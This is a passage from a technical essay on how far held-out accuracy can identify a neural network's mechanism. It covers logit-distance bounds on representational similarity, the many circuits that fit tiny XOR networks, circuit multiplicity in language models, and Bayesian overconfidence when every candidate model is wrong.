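| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Trained networks can also have similar test losses but different representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier ten times, from different random starting points, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They restricted the last layer to two dimensions, so that the classes had to spread out around a centre. Cats were always next to dogs, and cars next to trucks. But aeroplanes were next to birds in only five of the ten networks, and in four others frogs came between them. Trucks sat between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in another. These two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between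 their representations was only 0.55.

This pair shows that equal scores do not guarantee similar representations. It does not show the same for nearly equal predictions, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, higher than in any row of the table. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes, and a larger space would let a network place every class near all of its natural neighbours.

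The dissimilar representations that the theorem allows may be less common in larger networks. In a separate experiment with artificial data, the same researchers trained 20 small networks at each of five widths and kept those with over 90% accuracy. The wider the networks, the more their representations resembled one another. The counterexample rules out a guarantee based on KL divergence, but it doesn't show that training usually produces pairs with dissimilar representations.

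### Distances that do constrain the last layer

A guarantee is possible if the measure of distance gives unlikely outputs enough weight. Nielsen and colleagues proposed one based on log-probabilities. It measures how much the difference between the two networks' rescaled log-probabilities varies across inputs for each label, and across labels for each of a set of inputs. The distance is essentially the largest of these values. For the constructed pair, this distance stayed near 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

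They proved that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. The proof requires a stronger form of diversity, and it excludes networks in which two labels always have equal probability. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. For the two CIFAR-10 networks the distance was about 1.55, so the bound gives no information about them.

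Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, used a simpler measure. Let u(x) be the list of a network's logits for input x, shifted so that they add up to zero. The squared logit distance is the average of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖² over inputs, and it satisfies

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − (squared logit distance)/(Mμ).

Here μ is the smallest variance of one network's logits along any of the M directions available to them. If M = 10, μ = 1 and the squared distance is 0.5, the correlation is at least 0.95. If the logits barely vary along one of these directions, μ is small and the lower bound on the correlation falls.

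A second bound applies to a stricter measure of dissimilarity, which is zero only if the two networks also have identical output probabilities. This bound requires that any M + 1 of the label vectors span the whole space, a stronger condition than diversity. Both bounds apply only to the last layer and assume more labels than dimensions.

The paper also works out when a small KL divergence is enough. If both networks give every output a probability of at least τ, then

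squared logit distance ≤ (4 (log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

The factor 1/τ makes this bound nearly useless in practice. With ten classes, τ equal to one in a million and a KL divergence of 0.0001, it allows a squared logit distance of about 76,000, which is about 50 times the largest possible for two networks with such probabilities.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the consequences with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher learned to classify artificial bird images into 33 classes and to make 33 attributes, such as crest colour, linearly readable from its last layer. The students saw only the teacher's class outputs. Some minimised the KL divergence, and others minimised the logit distance, measured with either absolute or squared differences. The researchers then trained linear probes to read the attributes from each network's last layer.

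| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would succeed about 3% of the time, so the students trained on KL divergence had lost nearly all of this information. They still classified birds slightly better than their teacher, so a test of class accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

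However, the experiment does not cleanly test the theory, because part of the difference may come from how well each kind of training worked. The students trained on logits ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, the gap was smaller, with a mean canonical correlation of about 0.77 for logit training and 0.52 for KL training. The researchers have not yet tried the comparison on language models.

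These results suggest that comparing full lists of logits, instead of just top answers, is an easy way to improve held-out tests. Full lists constrain the last layer much more. But logits for very unlikely outputs may be mostly noise, and a measure that weights all outputs equally will penalise an account for failing to reproduce that noise.

### Earlier layers

Most mechanistic interpretations concern layers well before the last. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extended the theory to these. They split a network at some layer into a first part f, which turns the input into that layer's activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into the output. Their theorem compares two training runs of the same model and assumes that:

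- training reaches the best possible loss on unlimited data, and every network that reaches it computes the same outputs
- g is smooth and one-to-one, so different activations always lead to different outputs
- g changes the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L, whether it stretches or shrinks it
- the layer's activations fill a convex region, with no gaps or dents.

Under these assumptions, the activations from the two runs match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

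c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the greatest distance between any two activations in the layer and c depends only on the number of dimensions. The reasoning is that one can travel from the first network's layer to its output and then back into the second network's layer. If both second parts nearly preserve distances, so does this round trip, and a map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid motion.

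The guarantee is very demanding because the constant c is large. For three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so the permitted error is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014, which means the rest of the network must preserve small distances to within about 0.14%. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to test, but point out that common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

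The one-to-one condition is also a problem for many networks. If a classifier gives the same output for two different photographs of a cat that an earlier layer distinguished, it has discarded that distinction, so g is not one-to-one and the theorem does not apply. Much of what researchers want to explain is how a network discards irrelevant detail.

The theorem requires outputs that training fixes exactly. Its application to GPT-style language models treats the last layer as the output, but training fixes that layer only up to a linear map, which can stretch some directions far more than others. It seems that earlier layers could therefore differ by a stretch too, rather than only by a rigid motion.

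To test this idea directly, the researchers trained pairs of small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits. They varied how much the reconstructing half could distort distances. Pairs with less distortion had more similar compressed representations, as the theory predicts.

They also compared existing networks that differed only in their training run. After the best rigid alignment (with rescaling allowed), the average mismatch was 15% of the width of the representation for two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 21% for two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18. Separate training runs seem to produce broadly similar representations, but the remaining differences are too large to ignore.

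### The same representation is not yet an algorithm

Even a perfect match between training runs would not determine the algorithm. Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, where every run arrives at the same representation, from structural identifiability, where that representation also matches the process that generated the data. The first can hold without the second. For example, straight lines fitted to y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, all converge to y = x − 1/6 with enough data, even though the true relationship is a curve.

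An interpretation also has to describe the steps of a computation, and the last layer contains only their result. If two networks used the two XOR formulas but fed the same number into the same last layer, their logits and final representations would be identical. They would still respond differently if someone set an intermediate variable to 0.

Even a match at every layer would not show which algorithm a network runs. Two exact copies of a network have the same activations everywhere, so any similarity measure gives them a perfect score. But a researcher who did not know which algorithm the first copy runs would learn nothing more about it from the second.

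## Counting the mechanisms that fit one network

Different mechanisms can make the same predictions, but we cannot tell from one example of this how many mechanisms typically fit a network. In a small enough network, researchers can count them by listing every candidate and checking each one. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for tiny networks trained on logic gates such as XOR.

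A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output has 18 connections. Keeping some connections and deleting the rest gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible circuits, few enough for a computer to try them all. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the computer can quickly check each circuit on every input, which leaves no sampling error.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

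The experimenters searched in both orders that researchers use in practice. In the circuit-first search, they looked for subsets of the network that reproduce its output, then for ways to read the neurons in each subset as logic gates. One XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each and 45,543 in total.

One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations because there are many ways to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when exactly one is on, and 0.9 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as 1, but AND if the cut-off is 0.7. If each of five neurons could be interpreted in three or four ways, there would be between 243 and 1,024 combinations, although many would be ruled out because each gate's output has to follow from the gates before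 it.

Some interpretations in a count like this may be the same mechanism under different names. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 at a hidden neuron turns OR into NOR, and a matching change to the next gate keeps every prediction the same. Six hidden neurons allow 2⁶ = 64 such renamings, so a count that treats them as separate mechanisms overstates the disagreement. But some of the ambiguity is real, because no renaming turns one of the two XOR formulas into the other.

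The experimenters started from a proposed algorithm and searched for neurons that could hold its variables. They tested each assignment of variables to neurons, called an alignment map, with interchange interventions, which replace activations with those from another input. A map is perfect if every replacement has the effect expected under the algorithm, and minimal if it includes no unnecessary neurons. For two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect minimal maps.

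This result is more troubling than the 85 circuits because the test intervened inside the network. Two algorithms that respond differently to a change in their variables can both pass because each has its own alignment map, so the swaps change different neurons.

The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. It fell when one network learned several logic gates together, presumably because neurons that serve several tasks can be interpreted in fewer ways. The search also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

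*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports similar patterns in a follow-up on small Boolean networks. Wider hidden layers contained significantly more equivalent circuits, and simpler tasks led to more redundancy.

### Testing on more inputs

The four XOR inputs may be too few to tell circuits apart. A network trained on XOR also accepts inputs such as 0.9 or 10, and circuits that agree on the four clean inputs might disagree on those. *Which Circuit is it?*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, tested this on networks with two hidden layers of two to four neurons.

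The experimenters began by comparing logits instead of labels. These networks output a single logit, and the label is 1 whenever that logit is above zero, so logits of 0.1 and 9 produce the same label. Circuits with perfect accuracy did have different logits. But requiring an exact match would be too strict, and a looser requirement needs a rule for how much error is acceptable and on which inputs.

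They then added random noise to the inputs, and every circuit began to disagree with the full network. The two best circuits, 34 and 44, were still hard to tell apart. Near the input (0,0), circuit 44 seemed to follow the network's logits more closely, but circuit 34 matched its labels more often. Out-of-distribution inputs did not distinguish them either. These included (0,10), a stretched version of (0,1) for which the right answer is still 1.

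The experimenters had trained that network on inputs with noise of standard deviation 0.2. When they trained another with almost no noise (0.001), its circuits differed more, but their ranking depended on the test. Circuit 44 was more robust to noise than circuit 47 but did worse out of distribution. Under some kinds of noise, a few circuits outperformed the full network.

The rankings conflict because each test covers a different region of the input space. Training without noise constrains the network only at the four clean inputs. Elsewhere, its output depends on chance details of the training run, and deleting connections changes that output differently in each circuit. A circuit can therefore match the network closely near the clean inputs and poorly far from them, or the reverse. Nothing about XOR determines which region should count for more.

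Training with noise makes both the network and its circuits behave like ideal XOR over a wider range of inputs. Each circuit then predicts the network's behavior on new inputs more reliably, but the circuits become harder to tell apart. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from comparing two training settings in a toy network.

Testing on a wider range of inputs can rule out a circuit that disagrees with the network on some inputs. It cannot distinguish between circuits that compute the same function on every input, or determine which circuit to prefer when all of them make some mistakes.

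### Choosing the simplest circuit

Another remedy, choosing the circuit with the fewest connections, did not identify a single circuit in the LessWrong experiments, because different circuits with perfect accuracy had the same number of connections.

Choosing the simplest circuit can also give the wrong answer. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability". A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is A OR B. Running a circuit means setting every internal node outside it to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly. A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied, and no reasonable measure of simplicity can separate them because A and B play identical roles.

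Interventions on single nodes give a different result. The table lists the outputs when X is 1.

| | Ordinary run | A set to 0 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {B} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every column. The simplicity rule wrongly excluded it because the network has a backup pathway, and a minimal circuit leaves backups out. For cases without interventions, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the whole equivalence class, which here means reporting that either pathway is enough to produce the output.

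Researchers could instead train networks to be sparse in the hope that fewer circuits will fit them. In the follow-up on Boolean networks, two such methods correlated only weakly with uniqueness. One was L1 regularization, which penalises large weights and pushes many of them towards zero.

### Alternatives in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce a model's behaviour on the same task. The proof relies on the huge number of subsets of a model's connections. Suppose 30 connections each add a number between 0 and 1 to a total. They have over a billion subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 30, so at least two totals must differ by less than 0.00000003. If a difference that small doesn't change the model's answer, both subsets give the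 same answer. The theorem extends this idea to the lists of numbers that determine a language model's output, and also shows that the matching circuits can share few connections.

This is an existence proof, so it does not show how common such circuits are. It also does not show whether they correspond to anything the model does, because a subset could produce the right total by coincidence.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, searched for alternative mechanisms in pretrained models 12 neurons at a time, because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets. The models answered questions that require two facts, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from him to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question, "Who is the main character of The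 Lion King?" In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer (here, Simba), while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

Changing the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight. Among the questions where the full group worked, there were two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change the answer on 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. These alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. A small change can flip an answer the model is unsure of, so some of these subsets may be different ways of producing that small change rather than separate mechanisms.

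### Many circuits, one mechanism?

Different circuits may be just different samples of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C, the next word is D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits per model, 75 in total, using an algorithm that deletes connections whose removal barely changes the output.

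They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.37 for circuits from different bands and only slightly higher, 0.39, for circuits from the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently.

The circuits were much more alike in what they could do:

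- Circuits from one sample of a band worked about as well on other samples from that band, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.
- Some connections appeared in the circuits for only one condition. Adding them to the connections common to all five improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on their own.
- Connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models.
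- In those four models, swapping activations between prompts from different bands produced the expected answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as swapping within a band.

These results are good evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but they don't identify the algorithm. The transfer tests measure whether circuits give the right answers on new inputs, which is held-out accuracy. By that standard, the 85 XOR circuits would also count as one mechanism, since all of them are right on every input. The swaps test the model's internals, but they worked best in its later layers, where the activations may already contain the answer. The swaps could therefore succeed even if the model had computed that answer in different ways.

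Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt: copy a token from the prompt, or look up the answer in a memorised table. In six models, separate tests confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The method detected the difference in all six, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. But the two rules give different answers, so this control does not show that the method could separate two algorithms that always give the same answer.

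The connections that all the conditions share are the best evidence about the algorithm. They involve disproportionately many attention heads that attend to the previous token and, in the larger models, induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Together, these two kinds of head can carry out the copying task. Repeated extraction therefore removes some of the ambiguity by separating stable connections from incidental ones, but it remains unclear whether the model also contains independent backup pathways, like A and B in the small example.

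Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports much less agreement. Mahale extracted circuits for the indirect-object task from GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The circuits' behaviour also agreed barely more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The most common description of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

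The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. Also, about a third of Mahale's circuits have only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, which may be too few to reproduce the behaviour well. The low agreement among Mahale's circuits shows that researchers' choices strongly affect the result, but not that GPT-2 contains many equally good mechanisms.

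*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* makes the comparison without describing either mechanism. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, it makes variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then asks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If its own variant is closer in a fraction q of comparisons, the "congruity" of the two networks is

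1 − |2q − 1|.

If the networks share an interpretation, neither network's variant should be consistently closer, so q should be about 0.5 and congruity about 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

Congruity can distinguish algorithms that accuracy cannot. In one experiment, researchers wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four were based on sorting and two on counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, it averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This matches earlier findings that the families use different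 circuits.

However, congruity can only show that two networks are equivalent, not which of the XOR network's 45,543 interpretations describes its mechanism. Making the variants also requires knowing which components are outside the circuit, and in the XOR network that depends on which of the 85 circuits the researcher picked. Equivalence also depends on how detailed an interpretation has to be. If it only has to state the input and output, every network that computes the function implements it, so they all count as equivalent.

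Grouping circuits this way is reasonable when their differences don't matter for the purpose at hand. Someone who only wants to know whether a model copies from its prompt may not care which of several redundant connections it uses, but a person who plans to disable the copying by removing one pathway needs to know whether there is another.

### From toy networks to large ones

The XOR results show that perfect accuracy isn't enough to identify a mechanism, even in a network with a handful of neurons and four inputs, where researchers can check everything. The algorithm-first search shows that passing interchange tests isn't enough either. A toy network can establish both points because one counterexample refutes a general claim.

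The counts don't carry over to large models. In toy experiments, wider networks had more valid explanations, and networks trained on richer tasks had fewer. A language model is far wider than an XOR network but also does far more, so these two effects would change the count in opposite directions. In the Pythia experiments, an average of 74% of a circuit's connections were common to all five conditions in the smallest model, compared with 27% in the largest. This suggests that larger models have more alternatives for the same task, although part of the drop could come from noisier circuit extraction.

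## Choosing among explanations that are all wrong

Thousands of interpretations can fit a very small network perfectly. Interpretations of large networks nearly always make some mistakes, so researchers have to choose among candidates that are all wrong to some degree. A set like this, in which no candidate is true, is called misspecified. Choosing the candidate that best predicts held-out cases can then make researchers nearly certain of a winner that is no better than its rivals.

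### Posterior odds as a held-out score

Bayesian model selection ranks candidates by how probable each one makes the data. If a candidate has adjustable parameters θ, this probability is an average over their possible values, weighted by a prior distribution π(θ):

M = ∫ P(data | θ) π(θ) dθ.

M is the candidate's marginal likelihood. For two candidates, Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = prior odds × M₁/M₂.

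This is a kind of held-out test, because the probability of a whole data set is the probability of the first case, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. So log M is the sum of a candidate's log scores for predicting each case from the ones before it. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that log M also equals a sum of cross-validation scores, one for each p from 1 to n. Each score is the average log score per held-out case when p of the n cases are predicted from the rest, averaged over every way of choosing the p cases.

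Bayesian selection is consistent, meaning the posterior probability of the true model approaches 1 as the data grow. If several candidates are true, selection favors the one with the fewest parameters. This guarantee applies only if a true model is among the candidates, and it doesn't help choose between candidates that always make the same predictions, such as the two XOR formulas.

### Two wrong models of a fair coin

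Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied what happens when every candidate is wrong. In their simplest example, a coin is fair, but the only candidates are H₁, in which the probability of heads is 0.4, and H₂, in which it is 0.6. Both are wrong by the same amount, and they start with equal prior probability. After x heads in n tosses, the odds are

P(H₁)/P(H₂) = (0.4^x × 0.6^(n − x)) / (0.6^x × 0.4^(n − x)) = (0.4/0.6)^(2x − n).

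The exponent, 2x − n, is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of H₂ by 1.5, and each extra tail does the same for H₁. A lead of 12 gives one model a probability above 99%.

With a fair coin, the lead after n tosses is typically about √n. The lead shrinks as a share of the tosses, but the odds depend on its absolute size, which grows. After 1,000 tosses, a typical lead is 32, which gives odds of over 400,000 to one.

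With 1,000 tosses, the posterior probabilities of both models stay between 1% and 99% only if the number of heads is from 495 to 505, which happens in 27.2% of data sets. In the other 72.8%, one model gets more than 99%, and it is equally likely to be either one. With a million tosses, one model gets more than 99% in 99.1% of data sets, even though no data set of any size gives a real reason to prefer either model.

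Yang and Zhu then changed H₁ from 0.4 to 0.42, which makes it slightly less wrong than H₂. With enough tosses, H₁ will get nearly all the posterior probability, but with 1,000 tosses H₂ still gets over 99% of it in 14.8% of data sets. This error occurs in more than 1% of data sets for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

This happens because the better model's advantage is small compared with the noise. Its log score is higher by an average of 0.0074 per toss, or 7.4 over 1,000 tosses, but the difference between the two total scores has a standard deviation of 11.5. The advantage grows in proportion to the number of tosses and the standard deviation only in proportion to its square root, so the advantage becomes larger than the standard deviation at about 2,400 tosses.

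Mistakes are much rarer when the candidates err in the same direction. If the choice is between 0.4 and 0.42, the better model has the same average advantage of 7.4 after 1,000 tosses, but the standard deviation is only 1.3 because the two models' predictions are so similar. Mistakes are most likely when the candidates are about equally good but very different from each other, as rival mechanistic interpretations may often be.

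### Two wrong accounts of a network

The coin example has a direct parallel in interpretability. Suppose a network labels film reviews as positive or negative. Interpretation A is that it counts positive and negative words, and interpretation B is that it uses only the last sentence. In fact, it combines both cues in a way that neither interpretation describes.

Researchers test interpretations A and B on 5,000 new reviews. A and B make the same prediction on 4,000 reviews, and are right on 3,800 of those. They disagree on the other 1,000, where the network's label is equally likely to match either prediction. Computing posterior odds requires probabilities, so the researchers have each interpretation assign 60% probability to its own predicted label on the disputed reviews.

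Each disputed review is now like a toss of the fair coin. If the network agrees with B on 517 of them and with A on 483, B's accuracy is 86.3% and A's is 85.7%. The posterior odds in favour of B are then 1.5³⁴, or nearly a million to one. Correcting for the number of candidates tried would not help, because both accuracies are good estimates. The error is treating a tiny difference in accuracy as strong evidence that B describes the mechanism.

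Evolutionary biologists have had this problem with real data. They use Bayesian selection to choose among evolutionary trees, each with a simplified model of how DNA changes. Yang and Zhu report that the first such analysis gave a tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999, from only 739 positions in the DNA. Other analyses have given very high probabilities to conflicting trees. In one of Yang and Zhu's simulations, which used 10,000 positions and a slightly wrong model of DNA change, a false tree got a probability above 99% in 16.6% of data sets. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in well-known work in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where other measures of fit showed no large differences between the models.

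### Closest in KL divergence

With enough data, the winner among a few fixed candidate explanations is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, describes the same result for a model's parameters, which converge to the values that minimize this divergence. More data generally cannot correct the misspecification.

KL divergence measures the quality of predictions, so a candidate can score better without describing the mechanism more accurately. Suppose interpretation A gives its own label 58% on the disputed reviews instead of 60%. The example then matches the coin with candidates 0.42 and 0.6, so A will now win in the long run. But A's description of the mechanism, that the network counts words, hasn't changed. A wins only because it assigns a lower probability to predictions that are right half the time.

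In evolutionary biology, the closest candidate can even have the wrong structure. *Testing adequacy for DNA substitution models* describes long-branch attraction, which can occur when two fast-changing lineages are separated by a short branch. The lineages acquire some of the same changes by chance, and under an oversimplified model of DNA change, these may count as evidence of common ancestry. The estimate then converges on the wrong tree as more data is added.

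Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives another reason why the best predictor may not be the truest model. Shmueli distinguishes explanatory modelling, which uses data to test causal theories, from predictive modelling, which aims only to predict new observations. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

irreducible noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Bias comes from using the wrong form of model, and estimation variance comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. An explanatory model should have as little bias as possible, but some bias is acceptable in a predictive model if it reduces variance by more.

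For example, suppose y really depends on two variables, and someone leaves out the second. If its coefficient is β, its variance is v and its correlation with the first variable is r, the smaller model predicts better on average when

n β² v (1 − r²) < σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With β = 0.2, v = 1, r = 0.9 and σ = 1, this holds for any sample of up to 131 cases. A researcher with 100 cases would usually predict better by leaving out a real cause.

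This matters for interpretations with parts fitted to data, such as probes and alignment maps. Researchers can usually run a network on as many inputs as they like, so estimation variance is small. Correlation between components is harder to remove. If two components are always active together on ordinary prompts, r is 1, and an account that omits one of them will predict just as well however many of these prompts they use.

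*Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) argues that predictive performance is a good guide to explanation when all candidate models are causally consistent. This defence of predictive tests is reasonable, but it requires researchers to know enough about the causal structure already to exclude misleading candidates. In interpretability, that structure is usually what they are trying to find. The paper also makes the weaker point that a model that predicts poorly is more likely to have missed something important.

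The candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence isn't always selected in practice. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which half the data points lie exactly at (0, 0). In the other half, x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around zero. The candidates are polynomials of degree 0 to 50. They all wrongly assume the same amount of noise at every x, but the flat line y = 0 is the best of them in both KL divergence and squared error.

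As the data accumulated, the posterior nevertheless moved to complicated curves that predicted badly. A blend of many curves that all pass near (0, 0) can have a narrow predictive distribution there and a wide one elsewhere, which no single candidate can do. The blend therefore gets a better log score than the flat line, even though its predictions of y are worse.

In similar experiments, Bayesian selection eventually recovered, but it took much longer with 100 possible variables than with 50. This suggests it might never recover with an unlimited number, though Grünwald and van Ommen did not prove this for linear models. Standard alternatives, including cross-validation, also had serious problems. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to cause problems, and it is unclear how often real data behave like this. Still, a test set for an interpretation could easily mix trivial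 and difficult prompts in a similar way.

### Cross-validation as a way to find the true model

Most researchers who select by held-out performance use cross-validation rather than posterior odds. They repeatedly split the data, fit each candidate to one part and score it on the other. Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out a single case each time. Shao (1993) proved in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* that, for linear models, the probability that this method chooses the best predictive model does not approach 1 as the amount of data grows.

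Shao notes that, with a lot of data, leave-one-out cross-validation behaves like the Akaike information criterion (AIC). AIC scores a fitted model by taking twice its log-likelihood and subtracting 2 for each parameter. Suppose one candidate model is true and another adds a single useless variable. The useless variable fits noise, which raises twice the log-likelihood by a random amount. In large data sets, that amount exceeds 2 about 16% of the time, so AIC chooses the larger model that often, and adding more data does not lower the rate.

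This hardly affects prediction, because the coefficient of the useless variable shrinks towards zero. But someone who reads the selected model as a list of causes will include a false one. Similarly, a circuit chosen by cross-validation could contain a component that does nothing.

Holding out more cases makes this mistake less likely, because it leaves a smaller training set, and a model fitted to a small training set predicts noticeably worse if it has an unnecessary parameter. Fong and Holmes note that Shao's result requires the held-out share to approach 100% as the data grow, whereas the usual practice is to train on most of the data.

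The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts a penalty of ln n per parameter, where n is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, the penalty is about 6.9, which reduces the chance of including the useless variable to about 0.9%. That chance approaches zero as n grows, so BIC is consistent if a true model is among the candidates.

However, BIC also leaves out real effects that are small. If an effect is just below the threshold, leaving it out adds a squared error of roughly σ² ln n/n, while estimating it adds about σ²/n. With n = 1,000 cases, the error from leaving it out is nearly seven times as large, and the ratio grows with n.

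Yang (2005) showed in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* that this conflict is unavoidable, because no consistent selection method can have a worst-case prediction error that shrinks as fast as possible. Researchers therefore have to decide whether they want the true model or the best predictions before choosing a method. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) suggests using the data to judge which situation applies and then choosing AIC or BIC accordingly. This can work well for prediction, but it does not add a true model to the candidates.

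### Likelihood and accuracy on unfamiliar data

All these results assume that future cases resemble the ones used for selection. If they don't, the score can rank candidates in the wrong order. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies perplexity, a standard score for language models. Its logarithm is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so lower perplexity is better.

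In one study, researchers trained a transformer to decide whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of 1s, saving a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, copies with lower perplexity were almost always more accurate (the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities. This is only one model on one task, but it shows that the relationship can reverse.

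Confidence is responsible for much of this. If a model makes every prediction with confidence c and is right with frequency a, its log-perplexity on a yes-or-no task is

−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c).

A model that is right 90% of the time, always with 99.99% confidence, has an average log loss of 0.92. Assigning 50% to each of two possible answers every time gives a loss of 0.69, which is better because lower is better. So an interpretation that identifies the main mechanism but is overconfident about the exceptions can score worse than one that identifies no mechanism.

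Averaging can also hide mistakes. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a transformer of a common type can copy some sequence with near-certainty at every length, it must fail on other long sequences while its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. They tested this with strings of zeros. As the strings got longer, the model became unable to copy the same string with its last digit changed to 1, but the single wrong digit affected the average less and less.

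Lopez-Paz (2026) cites these results in *Against All Likelihood* to argue that high likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. A model of the true process may fit its training data worse than a model that relies on accidental correlations.

### Possible remedies

Bagging is the simplest way to reduce false certainty. It checks whether the winner would change with slightly different data. In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) draw about 100 new data sets from the original by sampling cases with replacement, compute the posterior for each, and average the posteriors. In the film review example, this lowers the probability of interpretation B from 99.9999% to about 86%. Drawing 178 disputed reviews each time instead of 1,000 lowers the probability further, to about two-thirds.

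If two wrong models are equally good, each model's ordinary posterior probability ends up near 0 or 1 at random. Its bagged posterior probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the new data sets are as large as the original, and approaches one-half if they are much smaller. In Huggins and Miller's example where one model is better by two standard deviations, the ordinary posterior overwhelmingly favours the worse model about once in 50 experiments. They put the chance that the bagged posterior gives the worse model more than 90% at about 7 in 100,000. Their own formula gives about 5 in 10,000, which is still a large improvement over the ordinary posterior.

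Bagging makes the method slightly too cautious when one of the candidates is true. It also divides all the probability among the candidates, so it cannot show that every candidate is wrong.

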